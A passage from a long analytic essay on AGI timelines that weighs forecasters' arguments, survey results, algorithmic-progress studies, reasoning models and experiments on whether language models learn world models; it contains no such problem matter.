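| Sutskever | Rejects the strong form | Accepts it for text, but thinks models generalise poorly | Thinks a further hundredfold is not enough | Doubts the strong form | Human-level learner: late 2030 to late 2045. Not short |
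| Kokotajlo | Needs the strong form only for AI research | Needs only enough for AI research | Needs growth for a few more years | Relies on time horizons, but nervously | AI that matches top experts: about the end of 2030, since moved earlier. Short |

Chollet has given up on pretraining as a route to AGI and still expects AGI around 2030, which shows that a person can hold both views. It doesn't show that program synthesis will work by then, and people who share his doubts about pretraining but not his hopes for program synthesis should expect a later date.

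Five well-known people are also a poor sample of those who hold these views. Three of them run organisations built around their own alternatives to current methods. Sutton has Oak Lab, Chollet has the research lab Ndea, and Sutskever has Safe Superintelligence. They know the technical problems better than most people, but they probably wouldn't have founded these organisations if they thought the solution was 50 years away.

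## Longer timelines held by people who accept much of the case

The four beliefs do not settle how far today's systems are from AGI. Ege Erdil, Dwarkesh Patel and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen all accepted much of the case for short timelines in 2025 but still expected AGI later. Each added a premise about what AI still lacked, and each had to answer the objection that AI would soon help to supply it by doing AI research.

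### Erdil and the work still to be automated

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Erdil put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and then co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, with Tamay Besiroglu, who has had similarly long timelines. Erdil is now at Google DeepMind.

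He accepts that AI will keep improving and thinks it may eventually cause explosive economic growth, but he couldn't find a trend that implies an early date. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and nobody knows how impressive a system must look before it can do that work. He therefore rejects the strong form of benchmark validity and extrapolates revenue instead.

Remote jobs in the United States pay about $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil scaled this up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs in other countries, and got roughly $20 trillion. He took that as the revenue AI would earn once it had automated remote work, and used the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to track progress towards it. Growth at a constant rate would reach that figure in seven or eight years.

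But he expected growth to slow. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice more since 2000. In his preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. He wrote that the exact figure mattered for the predicted date but not for his conclusion, because any slowdown would lead to a timeline of several decades.

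The conclusion also seems to depend on the figure, based on some rough arithmetic. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, and reaching $20 trillion from there takes 7.6 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate then falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
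| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 34 |

With a 10% slowdown the date is about 2035, which is later than a short timeline but not several decades away. (These round numbers put the 30% case later than Erdil's own median.) The slowdown has also been late to appear. In April 2025 Erdil put the whole industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning $100 billion a year.

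Erdil's other estimate compares chips with brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10^21 calculations a second. He assumes a human brain does 10^15, which would make those chips equal to only four million brains. He projected that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would buy around ten times the capacity of all human brains.

This estimate assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as a person to do the same job. Erdil defends the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do best at tasks that evolution did not prepare people for. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the research tasks given to AI agents. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the remaining jobs.

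Comparisons with the brain can give very different dates. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used one in 1999 to predict human-level AI in 2029, according to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*. His date and Erdil's could both be right, because Kurzweil was asking when such a system would first exist, while Erdil is asking when there will be enough computing power to do everyone's remote work.

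Erdil's timeline also depends on the belief that AI won't speed up its own development much until it has automated a large part of the economy. In a software-only singularity, AI improves AI software so quickly that progress takes off without many more chips. He doubted this because a researcher's job is as messy as other jobs, and because research needs data and computing power for experiments as well as ideas. He also thought many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale. He admitted these arguments were "not very strong". In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

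He has since moved towards the short-timeline view. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Patel and Kokotajlo from November, he put the chance of a software-only singularity at 10 to 20% over the next three years. This estimate is at least as high as his earlier one and covers less than a third of the time, though the two describe slightly different events. His median for "full automation" is now 2040, which may not mean quite the same as automating remote work.

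Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and he puts the chance of a software-only singularity within three years above 50%. Erdil's median is more than a decade later than Kokotajlo's, but he still gives roughly a one in five chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, so the two disagree less than their medians suggest.

### Patel and skills taught one at a time

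Patel based his objection on how labs were improving their models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he agreed that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but he thought they were becoming useful much more slowly. He expected AGI in the next decade or two.

At the time, labs were paying other companies to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, because they can learn on the job. Patel argued that if models were about to learn this way too, the training would soon be pointless, and if they weren't, AGI was not close.

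Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that labs could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way and next week's small task will be different. He argued that an employer can explain each new task to a person, but nobody can afford to build a training programme for each one.

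The labs' spending is weaker evidence than the example of the biologist. A lab that expected to have a human-like learner in 2029 would still want customers in 2026, and teaching a model to use Excel helps pay for the research. Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, instead of separately for each user. His stronger point is that most jobs depend on local knowledge that changes from day to day, which a lab can't teach in advance.

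He expected models to take another five to ten years to match people at continual learning. He rejected the argument that automated researchers could solve the problem sooner, calling it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI.

One reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* answered that these systems would only have to speed up ordinary AI research. An advance that is many years away at the current pace could then arrive much sooner. Suppose the missing ability would take N years at the current pace, and that after t years AI makes overall AI progress s times faster. The ability then arrives after

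t + (N − t)/s

years. Take Patel's upper estimate of ten years from December 2025, and suppose that the speed-up starts after two. If progress merely doubles in speed, the total is six years, or the end of 2031. If it becomes five times faster, the total is 3.6 years, or the middle of 2029. So even Patel's upper estimate is compatible with a short timeline, provided that continual learning is the last thing missing. He doubted that it was. He predicted that labs would have made significant progress on it by 2030 and that he would then be pointing to some other gap.

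Patel shortened his timeline in autumn 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it was most of a decade away.

The main reason was mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding deep new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas a lab mostly wants to know whether a new method makes training more efficient, which it can measure.

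His main observation about AI is still that models learn poorly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. His date moved by several years because he gave up the assumption that poor learning would also stop AI from doing AI research.

### Benson-Tilsen and the missing ideas

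Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing existential risk, doesn't think anyone knows enough about what is missing to say when it will arrive. In 2025 he debated Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Demski gave about a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, by which he meant AI that can do almost anything better than people. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4% chance that the AI labs' work at the time would lead to AGI by 2030.

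He accepts that AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, but not that this shows they are approaching general intelligence. He argues that when a computer does something that seemed to require intelligence, people should conclude partly that the computer is more capable than they thought and partly that the task needed less intelligence. In his example, someone who didn't know how a search engine worked might be amazed that a computer could suddenly produce excellent poems.

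He thinks a mind needs several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have worked out few of them. He argues that a model can't learn them from text, because people write down their conclusions and leave out most of the false starts and small judgements that led there. He also argues that a child works out what a chair is before learning the word, whereas a language model mostly copies the concept from people. He therefore rejects the strong forms of both the bitter lesson and the idea that prediction is understanding.

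Demski replied that labs had already overcome two limits. A model that only learns to predict human text can at best do what people do in writing. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it further. He also cited the BabyLM challenge, in which models reached roughly the level of GPT-2 after training on about as much language as a person learns from. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far worse at language than a person.

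Another participant compared the search for AGI to a game of whack-a-mole, in which researchers fix one weakness and another appears. Demski answered that AI researchers can fail as often as they like and try again. He also thought AI could speed up research without being creative, by doing the routine work and leaving human researchers more time to think.

Benson-Tilsen thought this would help only a little. He had in mind ideas that come from long struggle and that most researchers never have. He doubted that AI would make the search for them more than about twice as fast, and he didn't think the labs were looking for them. If he is right, s in the formula above would be close to 1 for what is missing, however quickly the labs improved their existing products.

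His low probabilities are harder to defend than his doubts. He argues that since nobody knows how far away the ideas are, a forecast should spread its probability over a long period. But someone who spread it evenly over the next 50 years would give 10% to the first five, or 2% a year. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance within about 10 to 15 years, which is at most 1% a year. To justify a figure that low, he needs a positive reason to think the ideas are far off, and his main one is that such ideas have been rare.

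He later wrote that he still basically believed everything in that post. The mathematical results of 2026 count against part of the evidence he used in 2025. At the time, both men agreed that models did badly on novel problems, and Demski had found that newer models made the same logical errors in proofs but hid them better. However, Benson-Tilsen had set a different test in the comments on his earlier post. He wanted to see AI invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those mathematicians invent, do insightful science on its own, or match current models after training on 300 times less data. If Ord is right, AI has not yet met the first of these conditions.

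Demski admitted that his median estimate for AGI depended on whom he had been talking to. It was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. That is a good reason to distrust a confident figure from either side of this debate.

### Capability and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, mainly make an argument about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, though they are often counted among those with long timelines. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes improving AI methods from building useful products and from people adopting those products. They expect large economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work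 around it.

Patel rejected this kind of explanation in December 2025, calling it "cope" for abilities the models lacked. He borrowed Steven Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who find work quickly without waiting for the economy to reorganise. An AGI should find it even easier, because it could read a company's files in minutes, and a company that had tested one copy would know what it was getting with the next.

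This is a good answer if the AI can learn a job the way a person does. It is much less convincing for AI that does some parts of a job well and others badly, because employers then have to reorganise the work around it. Diffusion could therefore be slow for today's systems and fast for AGI.

If AI has had little effect on most jobs so far, the reason could be that companies have been slow to rebuild their work around it, or that the models can't yet do the work. Large gains at companies that have already rebuilt would suggest the first explanation, and small gains would suggest the second. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats a related problem, the gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy ones, as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

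Slow diffusion does not directly affect when a lab builds an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, since the lab can use either one privately. But it could have a large indirect effect, because labs earn less and can buy fewer chips if customers adopt AI slowly.

Erdil's revenue forecast includes some time for diffusion, which a forecast of the first capable system leaves out, because AI can earn $20 trillion a year only after employers have adopted it. He expects the wider effects later still. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median for economic growth above 5% a year in the United States was between 2055 and 2060, at least ten years after the median he gave in 2025 for remote work.

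### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives one of the most distant AGI dates from a recent survey. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and the public. In the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

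Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, AGI becomes more likely than not only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. By the same reasoning, the experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. (These are approximations, because they combine medians from separate questions.)

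The institute's definition of AGI is strict. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question was also about when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it appeared. A footnote gives a different definition, under which AI has to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

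The institute did not ask about a looser definition, so the exact number of years the strict one adds is unknown. A comparison with TED-AI suggests that the strict definition explains only part of the gap. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires at least as much skill. Yet at the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for it were 15 to 20 years earlier than the panel's. Even if the conditions about cost, commercial release and agreement added five years, most of the gap would remain.

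Much of the rest probably comes from expecting slower progress. The institute also asked when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. The longest such horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. At one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in about September 2027, so the experts evidently expected the trend to slow a great deal. The superforecasters' median was 2028, so they expected less of a slowdown, but they put AGI only three years earlier than the experts did.

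Individual forecasters were already moving toward shorter timelines. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters who have published more than one date. Everyone in it who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date than before.

The panel also answered in the spring, before the evidence that changed Patel's mind. The Millennium Prize result came in the autumn. In November METR reported, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described many people reconsidering their timelines in response to the report. The LEAP experts may have done the same, so their median of 2050 may be out of date.

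## Whether general methods and more compute are enough

Sutton expects human-like AI about ten years later than some people who cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" do. The essay is compatible with both timelines.

### Sutton's essay

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gave four examples of general methods overtaking methods built on human knowledge. Most chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but about 20 years after the chess match, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves overtook that work. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical models.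 In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

In each case, Sutton saw that building in human knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but progress then leveled off and a method that could use more computation did better. He thought this happened because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. Search and learning seemed to him to be the two methods that scale without limit.

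Sutton's essay gives no date for AGI, and its examples show how hard it would be to derive one. Someone who had learned the essay's lesson from chess in 1997 could not have predicted that Go would take another 20 years, or that it would need learning from self-play, which played little part in the chess program. Sutton also did not claim that any existing method was good enough. The statistical models that won in speech recognition were the general method of their day, and a better one later replaced them. Language models could also be replaced, and Sutton now expects that they will be.

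The weak form of the bitter lesson is therefore compatible with AGI in 2030 or in 2080, because it helps researchers choose a direction but doesn't indicate how long the research will take. The strong form holds that the methods already in use need no further major idea. If that is true, the date of AGI depends only on how soon labs have enough compute.

### If ideas are missing

Suppose the strong form is false and AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. Missing ideas arrive one at a time and at random, on average one per ten years of work at today's pace. The expected number in four years is 0.4, and the chance of getting at least one by about the end of 2030 is

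1 − e^(−0.4) = 33%

If research runs twice as fast, 0.4 becomes 0.8 and the chance rises to 55%. If AGI needs three ideas, the chance at today's pace is only

1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²/2) = 0.8%

| Ideas missing | Today's pace | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 55% | 86% |
| Two | 6% | 19% | 59% |
| Three | 0.8% | 5% | 32% |

The number of missing ideas matters more than whether any are missing. For an even chance of AGI within four years, research would have to run 1.7 times as fast as today if one idea is missing, and 6.7 times as fast if three are. Two people who agree that current methods lack something can therefore still disagree about the date by decades. In 2025 Patel expected to find another gap once labs had made progress on continual learning, which was a good reason to predict a later date than if continual learning were the only gap.

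The example is too optimistic in one way, because labs also need time to develop an idea after finding it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and GPT-4 came out in 2023. The example may be too pessimistic in another way, because separate teams could look for all three ideas at once. If each idea independently had a 33% chance of being found, the chance of finding all three would be 3.6%, or 17% if research went twice as fast.

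### Where past gains came from

The rate of one idea per ten years was made up, but the history of language models gives some evidence of how much progress has depended on new ideas. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that algorithms had become about 20,000 times more efficient in nine years. They attributed about a fifth of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, which suggests that there was also a steady flow of many other improvements.

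Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and most of these innovations made training less than twice as efficient. Together, they made it 7.9 times as efficient, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

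When they compared the two designs at a better level of performance, however, the gain had grown to 29-fold. An innovation like this is scale-dependent, meaning that its advantage grows with the amount of compute. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error in predicting text falls as C^(−a) for an LSTM trained with compute C, and as C^(−b) for a transformer, with b larger than a. The transformer then matches the LSTM with an amount of compute proportional to C^(a/b), so its efficiency gain is proportional to

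C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found this roughly true of the innovations that came after the transformer.

Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer contributed a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, which changed how labs divided compute between larger models and more data, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer made up 72% of the total gain. Together with the Chinchilla correction, which also depends on scale, it made up 88%.

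What looks like steady invention may therefore be one or two inventions whose benefits grew each year with compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improvement, mixture of experts. Their algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

The extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 calculations, about five orders of magnitude fewer than the largest models they are used to describe. The exact multipliers could easily be wrong, although Epoch AI finds the general explanation plausible because some designs are known to scale better than others. The study also stops in 2023 and does not test improvements in data.

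Data may have mattered more than any algorithm since the transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs with public datasets from different years and trained models using up to 10^19 calculations. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They caution that the work on designs was still important, mainly because it stopped very large training runs from failing. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the data helped small models but became harmful with enough compute, much as Sutton would have predicted.

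Most progress at the frontier seems to have come from more compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes this progress to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute and only a 7.5-fold gain from algorithmic improvements shared across the industry. Technical progress was much more important below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. These figures exclude reasoning models.

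This history partly supports the bitter lesson. One general design made use of an enormous increase in compute, and most of the clever changes to it added little. But the strong form of the lesson would have been false in 2016. An LSTM trained on a 2023 budget would have matched a transformer trained on 352 times less compute. Training budgets were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so labs could have trained that transformer about four years earlier. By this measure, without the transformer the field would have been about four years behind in 2023, and further behind every year after.

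A missing idea doesn't have to stop progress completely. If AGI requires another advance like the transformer, labs could make up for not having it by using more compute, at great expense. But labs would have to wait for the idea if compute can't replace it, which Sutton thinks is true of continual learning.

### Research without more compute

Scale dependence also limits what researchers can achieve if their compute stops growing. They lose the larger gains that existing ideas would bring at greater scale, and they may overlook new ideas whose benefits don't appear in small experiments.

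*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. It seemed to offer little when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem. It became important once models were much larger. Josephson's team also tested three improvements that help at any scale. Combined, these produced a 3.5-fold gain on a small model, compared with the 10- to 50-fold gains reported for the transformer at large scale.

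Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He noted that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few experiments were nearly as large as the largest training runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. Both points seem right. Labs may not need a full-sized run to recognise a good idea, but the experiments they do need have probably grown along with the models.

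This changes the waiting-time example, which assumed ideas arrive at a fixed rate. Forethought argues that more compute makes scale-dependent ideas easier to find, because even a crude version of a good idea will beat a carefully tuned older method by a wide margin. If so, the rate should rise as compute grows and fall if growth stops. Some of the missing ideas may already be published but ignored because nobody has tried them at a large enough scale.

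Forethought also gives a reason for optimism about research with fixed compute. Each new level of compute may make different ideas worthwhile, and researchers have had little time to explore the ones that work at today's scale. Past progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to progress at today's scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research without being held back by a shortage of compute. He still thinks progress could be much slower if labs couldn't increase the size of their training runs.

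### Are reasoning models a new idea?

Reasoning models are the best recent test of the strong form of this belief, which is that existing methods need only more compute and no major new idea. They support it if they were only more scaling, because several years of rapid progress would then have come without such an idea. They count against it if they were a new idea themselves, since existing methods would then have needed one as recently as 2024.

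Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on science and mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute. Data from Anthropic's models suggested that about half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. The estimates are rough, with a plausible range from 1 to 100 times, and some benchmarks hardly improved. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold gain is worth more than a year and a half of scaling. Reasoning models therefore count as a new idea by the same standard as the transformer, though a smaller one so far.

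The argument for calling o1's approach scaling begins with Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which named both search and learning as general methods that improve with more compute. *o1 a technical primer* describes o1's ability to use more compute while answering as the missing piece of the bitter lesson. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning also depended on scaling to produce good enough pretrained models, and it would probably have been useless on GPT-2.

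Evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that reinforcement learning had improved from 10% to 19% accuracy on 120 competition problems. To find which individual choices produced the gain, they had the original model write the answers but used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. These substitutions affected only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model start with the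 word "Alright" recovered 35%.

The training may be more than the modest correction these results suggest, because 4% of a typical answer is about 250 choices, and each one affects everything that follows. Experiments on a small model also can't establish what much more reinforcement learning does to a large one. An ability that appears once in hundreds of attempts is of little use unless someone can pick out the successful attempt.

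Once the idea existed, labs could scale it up in a fairly predictable way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how a model's success rate R grows with training compute C. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the rate rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a long run closely predicted the second half. Their best recipe only combined existing methods.

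However, recipes had different ceilings, and some that looked better at small scale were worse at large scale. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. On the fitted curve, no amount of compute would have taken the earlier version past 52% with the same model and data. Compute alone was not enough in this case, but the fix was an engineering change, not a major new idea.

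Scaling reinforcement learning was also expensive. Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that labs needed 10,000 times as much of it to get the same improvement as letting models think 100 times as much when used. In November 2025, he expected perhaps another jump or two before it became too expensive, because it was no longer a tiny share of training compute. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has since doubled in speed suggests that reinforcement learning scales better than he thought, or that labs have found other improvements. Labs publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which.

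Reasoning training was therefore a new idea in 2024, and progress on it since then has come mostly from scaling. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes treats it as a change in what models can do, separate from gains in efficiency. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer add up to perhaps a tenfold gain in efficiency.

The waiting-time example requires counting past and missing ideas in the same way. If only the transformer (2017) and reasoning training (2024) count, the pace is about one idea every seven years. At that pace, the chance of finding one missing idea within four years is 44%, and the chance of finding three is 2%. Someone who also counts smaller advances might expect one every two years, which raises the chance of finding a single idea in that time to 86%. But more of these smaller advances are probably still missing,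 and if AGI needs six, the chance of finding them all within four years is again 2%. A forecaster who counts every useful method when estimating the pace, but only major breakthroughs when listing what is missing, will predict AGI too early.

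## Whether learning to predict produces understanding

How well reinforcement learning works depends on what a model has already learned by predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known argument that learning to predict text produces real understanding.

### Sutskever's argument

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sutskever explained his view to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, using the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and a model has to predict the next word. If the model knows only grammar, it can predict only that the word is a name. Knowing the characters narrows the choice, but to get the name right reliably, the model has to work out who committed the crime.

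Sutskever argues that better prediction means more understanding. Text has patterns because it was produced by people who think, feel and live in a physical world, and he calls it "a projection of the world". A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because anyone with the model could rebuild the text from a short list of corrections to its predictions. Superficial patterns allow some compression, but to compress the text much further, the model has to represent whatever causes the patterns.

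He gave two pieces of evidence. OpenAI had trained an early network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons came to track whether a review was positive or negative. Models trained only on text also learn that red is more like orange than like blue.

In an interview with Patel that year, Sutskever argued that a system trained to predict people could surpass them, because a good enough model could predict what someone with far greater insight than any real person would do. But he also thought AGI would quite likely differ somewhat in form from the models of the time. Even then, he was not defending the strong form of this belief, that good enough prediction produces all the understanding AGI requires.

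### Shortcuts

The argument works best for perfect prediction. A real model only has to predict well on average, on text like its training text, and it may manage that without understanding much. A model trained on many detective novels could learn that the culprit is often the helpful doctor nobody suspected. If the novel is famous, the training text may include a review that names the culprit.

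Training also gives a model little direct reward for solving the crime. The usual measure of error is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. If a model would otherwise give five suspects equal probability, identifying the culprit with certainty reduces its error on the name by 2.3 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per word averaged over a novel of 100,000 words. The true reward is larger because the same skill helps to predict other words, but a model could gain far more by learning the author's style.

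Experiments can test whether models learn the process behind their data or only shortcuts. Researchers mostly run these experiments in small artificial worlds, where they know exactly what that process is.

### Board games

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the moves of 20 million random games of Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The training data contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation alone does not explain this accuracy, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

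The researchers then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when it read an untrained model. They could also alter this activity so that the probe reported a different colour for one disc. The model's predictions then changed to fit the altered board, which shows that it was using what it had learned about the board.

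Later work strengthened the finding and showed its limits. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a much simpler probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. With all the data, each made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 3–6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Models first trained on ordinary text often did worse than those trained from scratch.

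*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen et al., 2025) examines how the model chooses its moves and finds that simple rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Some of these neurons detect when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal. The model seems to rely partly on many separate local rules, rather than learning one rule and applying it to every line on the board as a person does.

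Rules of this kind can fail in unusual positions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and matched them against opponents that always played legally. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent chose the moves the model rated most likely, in 67% when the opponent moved at random, and in 97% when the opponent picked moves to provoke an error. None of the 24 models followed the rules in every game. In most of them, the board position that a probe could read had no effect on the next move, unlike in the Othello model.

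### Orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then gave the model a little extra training to predict the force on each planet, but it did badly. Newton's law makes this force easy to calculate from the masses and the distance. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the model's answers and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law.

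Three commercial models, including OpenAI's o3, also did mostly badly on a smaller version of the test. The researchers gave them an orbit and a few of the force values without telling them that the numbers were forces. Models like these can state Newton's law when asked, so the difficulty was probably recognising that it applied.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to Vafa and colleagues' division of each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which meant the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the model more robust. A model given the last 100 positions learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler had, while the internal activity of a model given only the last two encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly.

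The model that fitted ellipses made better predictions because an ellipse drawn through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from only two. In this experiment, better prediction came with a less fundamental understanding of the physics, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutskever's argument.

However, the data contained only undisturbed orbits, which ellipses describe well. Vafa and colleagues had also left out the planets' pull on one another. If the data had included rockets and colliding moons, ellipses would have predicted badly and the force law would have been more useful. Sutskever's argument is therefore more plausible for a model trained on the whole internet than for one trained on a single kind of problem.

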